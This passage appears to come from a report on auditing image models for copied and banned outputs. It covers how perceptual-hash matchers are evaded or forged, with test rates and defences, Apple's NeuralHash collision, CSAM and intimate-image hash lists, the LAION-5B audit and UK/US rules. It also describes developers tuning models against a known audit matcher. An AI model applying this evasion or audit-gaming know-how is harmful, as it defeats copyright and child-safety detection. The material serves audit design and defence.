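With 1,080 flags in a million outputs, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 80%, the correction gives the right answer of 0.01%. But when copies are rare, the result is extremely sensitive to the estimated false-positive rate. An estimate of 0.09% would have more than doubled the answer, and an estimate of 0.11% would have given a negative number of copies. Checking all 1,080 flagged outputs by eye is more reliable. If 80 are real copies, dividing by the recall gives a total of 100, or between about 92 and 113 if the recall is between 71% and 87%.

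## Deliberate evasion and forged matches

An estimate of recall based on planted copies holds only if nobody has altered the real copies to escape the matcher. Someone who knows how an image matcher works can often make a copy escape it with changes that are hard to see, and can also make an unrelated picture match. How much this matters in an audit depends on who has a reason and a chance to tamper.

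### Who could tamper with an audit

A user may alter an output to hide where it came from. For instance, someone who sells generated pictures could edit one that copies a photographer's work and then post it. This is a problem for audits that collect outputs from the web. An auditor who prompts the model directly gets each output before any user can alter it.

A developer may have a stronger motive and better access. If the developer knows that an auditor will use SSCD with a threshold of 0.5, it can adjust the model or its filters until few outputs score above that threshold. The developer may do this in good faith, since anyone building a safeguard against copying needs some way to measure progress. But the scores may then fall faster than the amount of copying.

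Other people could tamper with the reference set. Someone might post a picture that the model generated and then submit it to the set as an older original. The matcher would correctly match the two pictures, but the finding of copying would be false.

Researchers test matchers at two levels of access. A tester with full knowledge has the matcher's code, its threshold and the details of any defence. A query-only tester can submit images and see their scores, but can't inspect the matcher itself. SSCD and PDQ are public, so a developer facing an audit that uses either one has close to full knowledge.

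### How often evasion succeeded in tests

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, tested eight neural hashes with and without DualShield, a defence they designed. Without it, evasion succeeded on average 98.6% of the time with full knowledge and 20.6% of the time with queries only. DualShield reduced these rates to 11.8% and 1.3%. It has two parts:

1. Before publishing an image, its owner adds a faint pattern, chosen so that later copies will match it by a wider margin.
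2. When comparing two images, the matcher adds random noise to both, repeats the comparison many times and takes the majority verdict.

Each pair of figures in the table gives the rate without DualShield, then the rate with it. The last two rows are versions of CertPHash, a hash with a mathematical guarantee.

| Hash | Evasion with full knowledge | Evasion with queries only | Copies missed after light ordinary edits | Unrelated pairs matched |
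|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 100% → 20.6% | 35.2% → 4.4% | 0% → 7.7% | 0% → 0% |
| DINOHash | 100% → 14.0% | 15.6% → 0% | 0.5% → 2.8% | 0% → 0% |
| HybridHash | 100% → 1.0% | 22.0% → 0% | 0% → 0.5% | 0.1% → 0.3% |
| SSCD | 100% → 3.3% | 73.1% → 5.9% | 0.5% → 23.6% | 0% → 0% |
| SimDINO | 100% → 43.7% | 16.6% → 0% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 0% → 0% |
| ViT2Hash | 100% → 12.0% | 2.3% → 0% | 0.1% → 3.9% | 0.1% → 0% |
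| CertPHash, PhotoDNA version | 94.2% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0.8% → 0.3% | 5.9% → 5.7% |
| CertPHash, PDQ version | 94.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

The evasion rates are averages over three limits on how much the tester could change an image. With DualShield in place, full-knowledge evasion succeeded 0.09% of the time at the smallest limit, 4.6% at the middle one and 30.8% at the largest, where the changes also damaged the image most.

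SSCD, the matcher most used in audits of image models, was by far the easiest to evade with queries only. Sun and colleagues compared its outputs by the share of differing bits, so the evasion rate may be different for the cosine similarity that auditors use. DualShield helped a great deal, but it also made SSCD miss almost a quarter of copies with light ordinary edits. In a mix of copies with query-only tampering and copies with light edits, DualShield would reduce total misses only if more than about a quarter of the copies were tampered with. Few audits are likely to face that much tampering.

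The averages also include the PDQ version of CertPHash, which matched every unrelated pair in the test. That makes it useless for finding copies, so its perfect score against evasion means little. Leaving it out raises the average full-knowledge rate with DualShield from 11.8% to 13.5%.

The zeros in the last column come from only 2,000 pairs per hash, so the true false-match rate could be as high as about 0.15% per comparison. At that rate, checking one output against 12 million reference images would produce about 18,000 false matches.

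### What a certified radius guarantees

Tests cover only the methods of evasion that somebody has tried. A certified radius is a proof that no added change below a certain size can turn a match into a non-match, whatever method produced it. To measure the size of a change, square the change in each colour value, add the squares and take the square root. With DualShield, the radius comes from the noisy comparisons:

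radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy comparisons that match, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Sun and colleagues set σ to 0.1, which gives a radius of about 0.1 when p is 84% and 0.299 when p is 99.86%.

They report an average radius of about 0.3 for all eight hashes, but 0.299 is the highest value their procedure could give, so the similar radii don't show that the hashes are equally robust. The radius is limited because, even if all 5,000 noisy comparisons match, the cautious estimate of the match rate is only 99.86%. A hash that matches everything also reaches the maximum, as the PDQ version of CertPHash did.

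A radius of 0.3 is also very small. Each test image had 786,432 colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.3 spread evenly across them would move each value by 0.0003, less than a tenth of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. Medium-quality JPEG compression changes an image about 60 times as much. In practice the defence held up against much larger changes, but the proof doesn't cover them.

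*CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had earlier built a guarantee into the hash itself. It calculates the full range of hashes that a limited change to the input could produce. In a toy example, an input between −1 and 2 is multiplied by 2, then 3, then 4, and any negative result after the first two steps is set to zero, so the output must lie between 0 and 48. If every hash in the calculated range still counts as a match, no change within the limit can evade the matcher. Training adjusts the network to keep these ranges narrow.

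With CertPHash, Yang and colleagues could guarantee a match for all 10,000 of their test photographs, even if every colour value changed by up to 8 out of 255. Conventional training against tampering gave a guarantee for only 0.01% of them. In a similar analysis of handwritten digits, they proved that about 95% of test images could not collide with one another, but the calculation was too demanding for larger networks. The photographs were only 64 pixels wide, and CertPHash requires training a new hash instead of protecting an existing one.

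A guarantee against evasion isn't enough if the hash also matches unrelated images, as the two CertPHash rows in the table show. The PhotoDNA version matched 5.7% of unrelated pairs with DualShield. At that rate, checking one output against 12 million reference images would produce about 680,000 false matches. Yang and colleagues found almost no false matches in most of their own tests, so the result may depend on how Sun and colleagues set up the hash.

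### Why these defences fit audits poorly

DualShield's first part requires the owner to treat each image before publishing it. Most of the pictures in a model's training data have been online for years, so anyone who wants to evade a match can start from the untreated version. An auditor could still use the noisy comparisons alone, but those reduced full-knowledge evasion only to 43.8% and query-only evasion to 18.0%. They would also be too slow to use on every pair in a large search, since Sun and colleagues used 100 noisy comparisons to reach each verdict and another 5,000 to certify it.

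The treatment also noticeably changed the texture of some pictures when the researchers tuned it for DINOHash or HybridHash, and a photographer might not accept that change.

Both guarantees cover small changes to an existing file. A copy that a model has redrawn can differ from the original by far more than that, so a certified matcher can miss it as easily as an uncertified one.

### Forged matches and Apple's NeuralHash

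The best-known forged match involved a system that Apple announced in August 2021 but never put into use. iPhones would have checked photos against a list of hashes of known child abuse images as users uploaded them to iCloud storage. On 18 August a developer published a version of NeuralHash, the system's hashing algorithm, that he had reconstructed from the phone's software. Another user then produced a collision, two different images with the same hash, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021).

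Apple replied that this was a generic version of NeuralHash and not the final one. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions as well. Apple also pointed to other safeguards, which Apple (2021) describes in a review of possible threats to the system:

1. Apple can't see any matches until an account has about 30 of them.
2. A second, independent hash then checks the matching images, specifically to reject any that someone has altered to fool NeuralHash.
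3. Human reviewers look at a low-resolution version of what remains before reporting anyone.

The second hash ran on Apple's servers, and Apple kept its details private. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) quotes a news report saying that an attacker would also have had to get more than 30 forged images onto the victim's phone. The security researcher Nicholas Weaver told reporters that a forger could only "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images".

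The minimum of 30 matches protects much better against accidental matches than against forged ones. Apple assumed that NeuralHash would wrongly match one photo in a million. If such errors are independent, even an account with five million photos would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching 30 false matches. But a forger who can make one false match can make 30 with more work, so the main obstacles to forgery are the second hash and the human reviewers.

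Keeping the hash list secret also gives only limited protection. The blog Educated Guesswork points out that anyone who has a listed image and knows the algorithm can compute its hash. This weakness is even greater in an audit for copied training data, because the originals are often public.

Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022 after a backlash over privacy (KSL NewsRadio, *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*, 2022). Its stated reasons included the risk that data thieves would exploit the system and that scanning could lead to "bulk surveillance" (IAPP, *Apple details CSAM scanning halt*, 2023). The collision proved that people could forge NeuralHash matches, but because Apple dropped the plan, nobody found out how well the other safeguards would have worked.

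### Accidents are the more general problem

NeuralHash also produces accidental collisions. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 unaltered photographs of celebrities and found 12 collisions between different pictures. An equally large set of pictures without people produced none. If a 96-bit hash spread images evenly over all its possible codes, the first collision would take about 280 trillion images, but faces are so alike that NeuralHash produced one after only about 70,000. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced their results.

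They also found that PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of near-identical images at one threshold and 17.8% at a looser one. Some of these were separate photographs of the same person in almost the same pose, which aren't near-duplicates in the usual sense, so the miss rates for real copies may be lower.

Accidental misses affect every audit. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), even the best detector tested missed 24.5% of images after ordinary edits, at a threshold that allowed one false match in 10 million comparisons. Deliberate evasion matters only if someone has both a motive and access to the outputs or the model. An auditor who samples a model directly, with a matcher that the model's developer doesn't know about, has little reason to expect an evasion success rate near 98.6%.

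Choosing a matcher for its resistance to tampering can therefore be a mistake. *DINOHash* presents a hash trained to withstand deliberate changes and meant for tracing AI-generated images. In Sun and colleagues' tests, testers with full knowledge of the hash evaded it every time. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' test of ordinary edits, it found 23.7% of copies, while SSCD found 71.2%. Its short 96-bit code probably explains part of that gap, but an auditor using it would still miss many more copies than one using SSCD.

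### Safeguards for an audit

Using several matchers makes tampering harder if they fail on different images. Suppose two matchers have recalls of 80% and 70% and make independent errors. Flagging an output when either one matches raises recall to 94% and makes evasion harder, because a copy has to escape both. Requiring both to match makes forgery harder but lowers recall to 56%. An auditor can flag outputs when either one matches, then have people review them and reject the false matches.

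Matchers often share weaknesses. Kazempourradi and colleagues added a second check for whether local details in the two images lined up. When they set it to allow no more false matches than the first matcher alone, the combination found 60.9% of copies, compared with 61.2% for the first matcher. Many of the false matches were near-copies of the same product design, and their details did line up. A second matcher is more useful against a forgery made to fool the first, which is why Apple added one.

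An auditor can keep a developer from having full knowledge of the matcher and threshold by keeping them secret until the audit is over. But SSCD's 73.1% evasion rate shows that this may not be enough if the developer can submit images and see their scores, so the auditor should withhold the scores too. Secrecy also makes outside checks harder. Scheffler and Mayer note that when a service keeps its hash list secret, users can't readily verify that it looks only for what it claims. Apple planned to publish a code computed from its whole encrypted list, so that people could check that every phone had the same list without seeing the entries. An auditor could similarly publish a cryptographic hash of the chosen settings before the audit and reveal the settings afterwards, to show that they hadn't changed.

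Human reviewers are good at spotting forged matches because the two pictures usually look nothing alike. But they catch evasion only if they also check some outputs that the detector didn't flag.

Planted reference items need a different check. Apple planned to use only hashes independently submitted by child safety organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions, so that no single government could add an entry. Its reviewers would also have judged whether a flagged photo showed abuse, not whether it resembled a listed image. In a copyright audit, a planted original may look exactly like the output, so the reviewer needs dated evidence of where the original came from, as with any match found on the web.

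## Checking outputs against lists of banned material

Unlike copies of novels or product photographs, reference copies of banned material may be illegal for an auditor to have. Auditors can use hash lists instead, but these don't cover new banned images, which are often what an auditor of a generative model most needs to find.

### How organisations compile the lists

Two of the main specialist organisations that keep lists of child sexual abuse images are the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). People report suspected images to the IWF, whose analysts decide whether each one is illegal. The charity then shares hashes of the illegal images with platforms. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* describes Report Remove, a service that lets under-18s report pictures of themselves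 to the same analysts. Because a trained person has already judged the original, a correct match is strong evidence that the matching picture is illegal too.

StopNCII.org, the leading database for intimate images shared without consent, has the person in the picture compute the hash on their own device and submit only the hash, as the head of the charity behind the database explains in a statement from Ofcom (2026). This spares people from showing an intimate picture to a stranger, but it also means that the database's staff can't check that the hash came from one. Even a reviewer who sees the picture may not be able to tell whether it is banned, because that depends on whether the person in it consented to its being shared.

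Technology companies share hashes of terrorist images and videos through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. But the same footage of an attack can appear in propaganda and in a news report, so a match identifies the footage but doesn't show whether a particular use of it is illegal.

An independent auditor may have trouble accessing any of these lists. The organisations that run them generally share them only with approved partners, and Ofcom expects platforms to protect their copies from unauthorised access.

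### Why auditors can't hold the material

In the UK it is a crime to make or possess an indecent photograph of a child, and the law treats a realistic computer-generated image the same way. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) includes both in its definition of a child sexual abuse image. An auditor can't safely assume that a research purpose is a defence.

Auditors can't collect originals of banned material, ask volunteers to grade pairs of images or publish examples for others to check, as they can with other material. Dalins and colleagues could test PDQ on child exploitation images because their team included police.

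A hash list lets auditors check for banned images without holding the originals, but if the model produces a banned image during an audit, the auditor has made one and has it on a computer. The auditor therefore needs legal authority before sending the first prompt.

### A new image has no entry

An image gets onto a hash list only after somebody finds, assesses and hashes it. A newly generated image will therefore match only if it closely resembles one already on the list, for instance because the model has memorized that image.

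A clean result therefore sets very different limits on two kinds of output. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 independent outputs with a matcher that has 80% recall, and none of them matches. By the formula for an audit that finds nothing, the 95% upper bound on the rate of copies of listed items is 3/(0.8 × 10,000), or about 0.04%. To get a bound for all banned outputs, the auditor also has to know k, the share of them that are near-duplicates of listed items:

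upper bound = 3 / (k × r × n)

Here r is the recall and n is the number of outputs. If k is 1%, the bound rises to 3.75%, so hundreds of the 10,000 outputs could be banned images even though none matched. If k is zero, there is no bound. The auditor can't work out k from the matches, and k may well be close to zero for a model that rarely copies its training data.

IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) gives the total amount of AI-generated abuse material its analysts found in 2025. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives the IWF's count of videos, and The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the IWF's count of reports.

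| AI-generated material identified by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 |
| Images and videos | about 7,000 | 8,029 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,440 |

(The 2024 total is calculated from the IWF's statement that the number rose by 14%.) If the videos are part of the total, the number of still images fell by about a third, and video accounts for all the growth.

None of these figures separates altered versions of listed images from entirely new ones. Separate figures would give a rough idea of k, but only for material in circulation, which may differ from what a particular model produces.

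The 491 reports are also only about 0.16% of the 312,030 that the IWF confirmed in 2025. The true share may be higher, because investigators find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic images from real photographs and may be counting some generated images as real (Desmarais, 2026, *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds*). Children's reports suggest that the problem is still growing. Report Remove received 420 reports of images that children believed were fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025, though some of those images may come from ordinary editing software.

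### Classifiers and human reviewers

An auditor needs a classifier to find banned images that aren't on a list. Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are banned, and a classifier finds 90% of banned images and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 109 outputs, of which only 9 are banned. Only people with legal authority to view these outputs can sort through them, whereas in a copyright audit anyone could sort through 109 outputs in an hour.

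Outsiders also have little way to check a classifier's stated error rates, since that requires a labelled collection of banned images, which even the developers may lack. Ofcom's draft accuracy standards allow for developers who built a tool without access to its training data or to its inputs and outputs.

Human reviewers have to look for misses as well as false alarms. In its draft guidance on intimate images, Ofcom advises platforms to review some content that their systems did not flag, including items found through user reports and complaints. An unreleased model has no users to report what the matcher and classifier missed, so its auditor has to rely on a sample of unflagged outputs.

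Unlike the IWF's analysts, reviewers in a model audit already know that the picture is synthetic. They still have to decide whether it is illegal and whether it reproduces a photograph of a real child. A match with a hash list can help with the second question, and would suggest that the model was trained on an image of real abuse.

### The LAION-5B audit

An auditor with access to the training data can look for such images directly. The best-known example is David Thiel's 2023 audit of LAION-5B for the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied misuse of the internet. LAION-5B was a list of links to more than five billion web images, with their captions, and was the source of Stable Diffusion's training images.

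Thiel used several methods together:

1. LAION's own safety scores narrowed the search to the links most likely to lead to explicit images.
2. PhotoDNA and other hash checks identified known abuse images among them.
3. A search for similar embeddings turned up further candidates near the known images.
4. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully examine such material, confirmed matches where it could.

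The researchers did not view the images themselves. The audit identified 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, or 31%. The other 2,218 were unconfirmed but not necessarily innocent, so 31% isn't the precision of the search. The true number in the collection was probably higher than 1,008, because the search began with images that one classifier had scored as unsafe and would have missed any that it scored as safe.

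The third step found some images that were on no list until outside experts examined them, so checking hashes alone would have missed them.

LAION took the collection offline after the audit. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, having removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations, including the 1,008 links from the Stanford audit. Many of the links may already have been dead, so it is uncertain how many abuse images a developer could have downloaded.

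Removing such images from training data is worthwhile in itself, and a model can't memorize a photograph it wasn't trained on. But removing them doesn't prove that the model can't produce banned material. Image models can generate scenes that appear in none of their training pictures, so an audit has to test the outputs as well.

### Ofcom's rules on intimate images

The most detailed official rules on hash matching apply to platforms. On 18 May 2026 Ofcom decided to recommend that certain services use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent. A service may use another method if it can show that it is equally effective. The measure took effect on 30 September, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). By 26 October Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites.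 Firms that break their legal duties risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

The measure covers services at high risk of intimate image abuse if they mainly host pornography, store and share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK. It also covers large services at medium risk. Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), what these services should do with a match depends on whether the hash is verified, meaning that somebody had determined that the original was intimate image abuse by the time its hash went into the database. Hashes that people submit to StopNCII from their own devices would presumably count as unverified.

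- **First match with an unverified hash:** the service should treat the picture as possibly illegal and review it.
- **Any other match:** the service may remove the picture without reviewing it, if it has enough confidence in its system. Otherwise it should review the picture.

Read literally, this leaves a gap. Suppose the first picture to match an unverified hash is a false positive, such as a holiday photograph with a similar hash. The reviewer clears it, but nobody has yet seen the picture the hash was made from. The service could then remove the next match without a review, because it is no longer the first. Changing the matcher's settings resets the count, and services should also have people check an "appropriate proportion" of all matches, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

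Ofcom is more careful about when a service should delete a hash from the list. If a reviewer finds that a matching picture contains no banned material, that is evidence against the listed hash only if the picture's hash appears to be identical to it. Otherwise, the listed hash may be correct and the match a false positive.

Ofcom doesn't set a threshold, a maximum error rate or a fixed percentage for human review. Each service has to choose its own balance between precision and recall, based on how common the abuse is on the service, how many matches are false and how well the service catches those errors. It should record its reasons and review the balance at least every six months. The draft guidance recommends more human review for unverified hashes, but accepts that less may be appropriate if the system is reliable and a delay would prolong serious harm. This flexibility makes sense for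 services that differ greatly in size and risk, but it also means that an auditor can infer little about a matcher's recall from a service's compliance.

### Rules for uploads, not for models

These rules govern what users post. Ofcom (2026) describes hash matching as a way to catch further attempts to upload the same image or similar versions of it. The code also covers images that people generate on a service and share publicly there, so it could apply to an image generator built into a social network. But the service only has to check each picture as it appears, and doesn't have to prompt the model to find out what it can produce.

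If a service's database doesn't support perceptual matching for video, Ofcom accepts cryptographic hashes. These can stop people from reposting the same file, but they would be useless for auditing a video model.

On 16 November 2026 the government announced further rules for platforms (DCMS, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material*, 2026). Pornography sites would have to use hash matching to find known child sexual abuse images, and platforms would have to use it to find terrorist material. In the same announcement, the IWF welcomed a new responsibility for services to act against *unknown* abuse material. The measures went before Parliament that day. The May amendments had to wait 40 days there and another 21 days after Ofcom issued them, so on the same timetable the new measures could not take effect before January 2027.

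### Accuracy standards without a maximum error rate

Ofcom can also order a particular service to use accredited technology against terrorist content or child sexual abuse. To be accredited, a tool must meet minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) contains the draft standards, dated 8 May, with the starting date left blank. The government published the final version on 4 September (UK government, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*, 2026).

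The draft standards score the evidence a developer supplies about a tool, but don't specify how accurate the tool must be. The developer answers a series of questions, and an assessor gives each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is missing or misleading. The score for each objective is the percentage of available points earned. A tool needs at least 80 for its performance metrics, 40 for every other objective, and 60 for each of four broader areas: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability.

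Suppose the objective on performance metrics had four questions. Grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1 would give 16 out of 20, or 80, which is just enough. Replacing the 1 with a 0 would give 75, and the tool would fail. (The tool also needs an overall score of 60, but this adds nothing, because the overall score is a weighted average of four scores that must each be at least 60 already.)

The developer has to report the false-positive rate and show that the tool suits its intended use, but the draft sets no maximum for that rate. Two tools could both get full marks for their evidence even if one had 100 times the false-positive rate of the other. Ofcom also rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). An auditor using an accredited tool will therefore still need to estimate its recall and false-positive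 rate on the outputs of the model being tested.

Publishing the standards doesn't by itself require anyone to use an accredited tool. Ofcom must first decide that an order is necessary and proportionate for a specific service. Ofcom says it can give such orders only to search services and to services where users may encounter content from other users. An image generator that shows each picture only to the person who requested it doesn't appear to fall into either group, unless the product includes a search engine.

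### The US Take It Down Act

The US law on intimate images depends on people reporting them. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image shared without consent, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request (US Federal Trade Commission [FTC], 2026). The person pictured, or someone they authorise, must sign the request, help the platform find the image, and state in good faith that it was shared without consent. The law also covers "digital forgeries", including images made with AI, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

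Whether a platform needs near-duplicate detection could depend on what "identical copies" means. If it means identical files, a platform could comply by using cryptographic hashes and leave a cropped or recompressed copy online. If it means the same picture, the platform would need a perceptual hash or something similar. The law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes parts of the duty to find copies as still uncertain. The FTC encourages platforms to go further by hashing removed images and sharing the hashes with StopNCII or NCMEC, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*.

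Like the British rules, this part of the Act applies to services that host users' content. It doesn't require a developer to test whether a model can make such images, and it requires a platform to remove a newly generated image only after someone makes a valid request.

### Who may test a model

In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let "authorised testers" check a model before its release to see whether it can generate child sexual abuse images. Comparing outputs with a hash list can't establish this. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that technology firms and child safety charities would be able to run the tests.

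The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but not all of it came into force then. Only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWF. Before testing a model for such images, an auditor would need to confirm that the testing power is in force and covers the auditor. Working for a charity or an AI company would not be enough without authorisation.

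The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. In August 2026 the official text still marked the offence as not yet in force. A general-purpose image model isn't obviously such a tool, but a version adapted for this purpose would be. The Act provides defences for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and for those who assist Ofcom with its online safety work. Neither defence names independent auditors. The accused has to prove that the defence applies.
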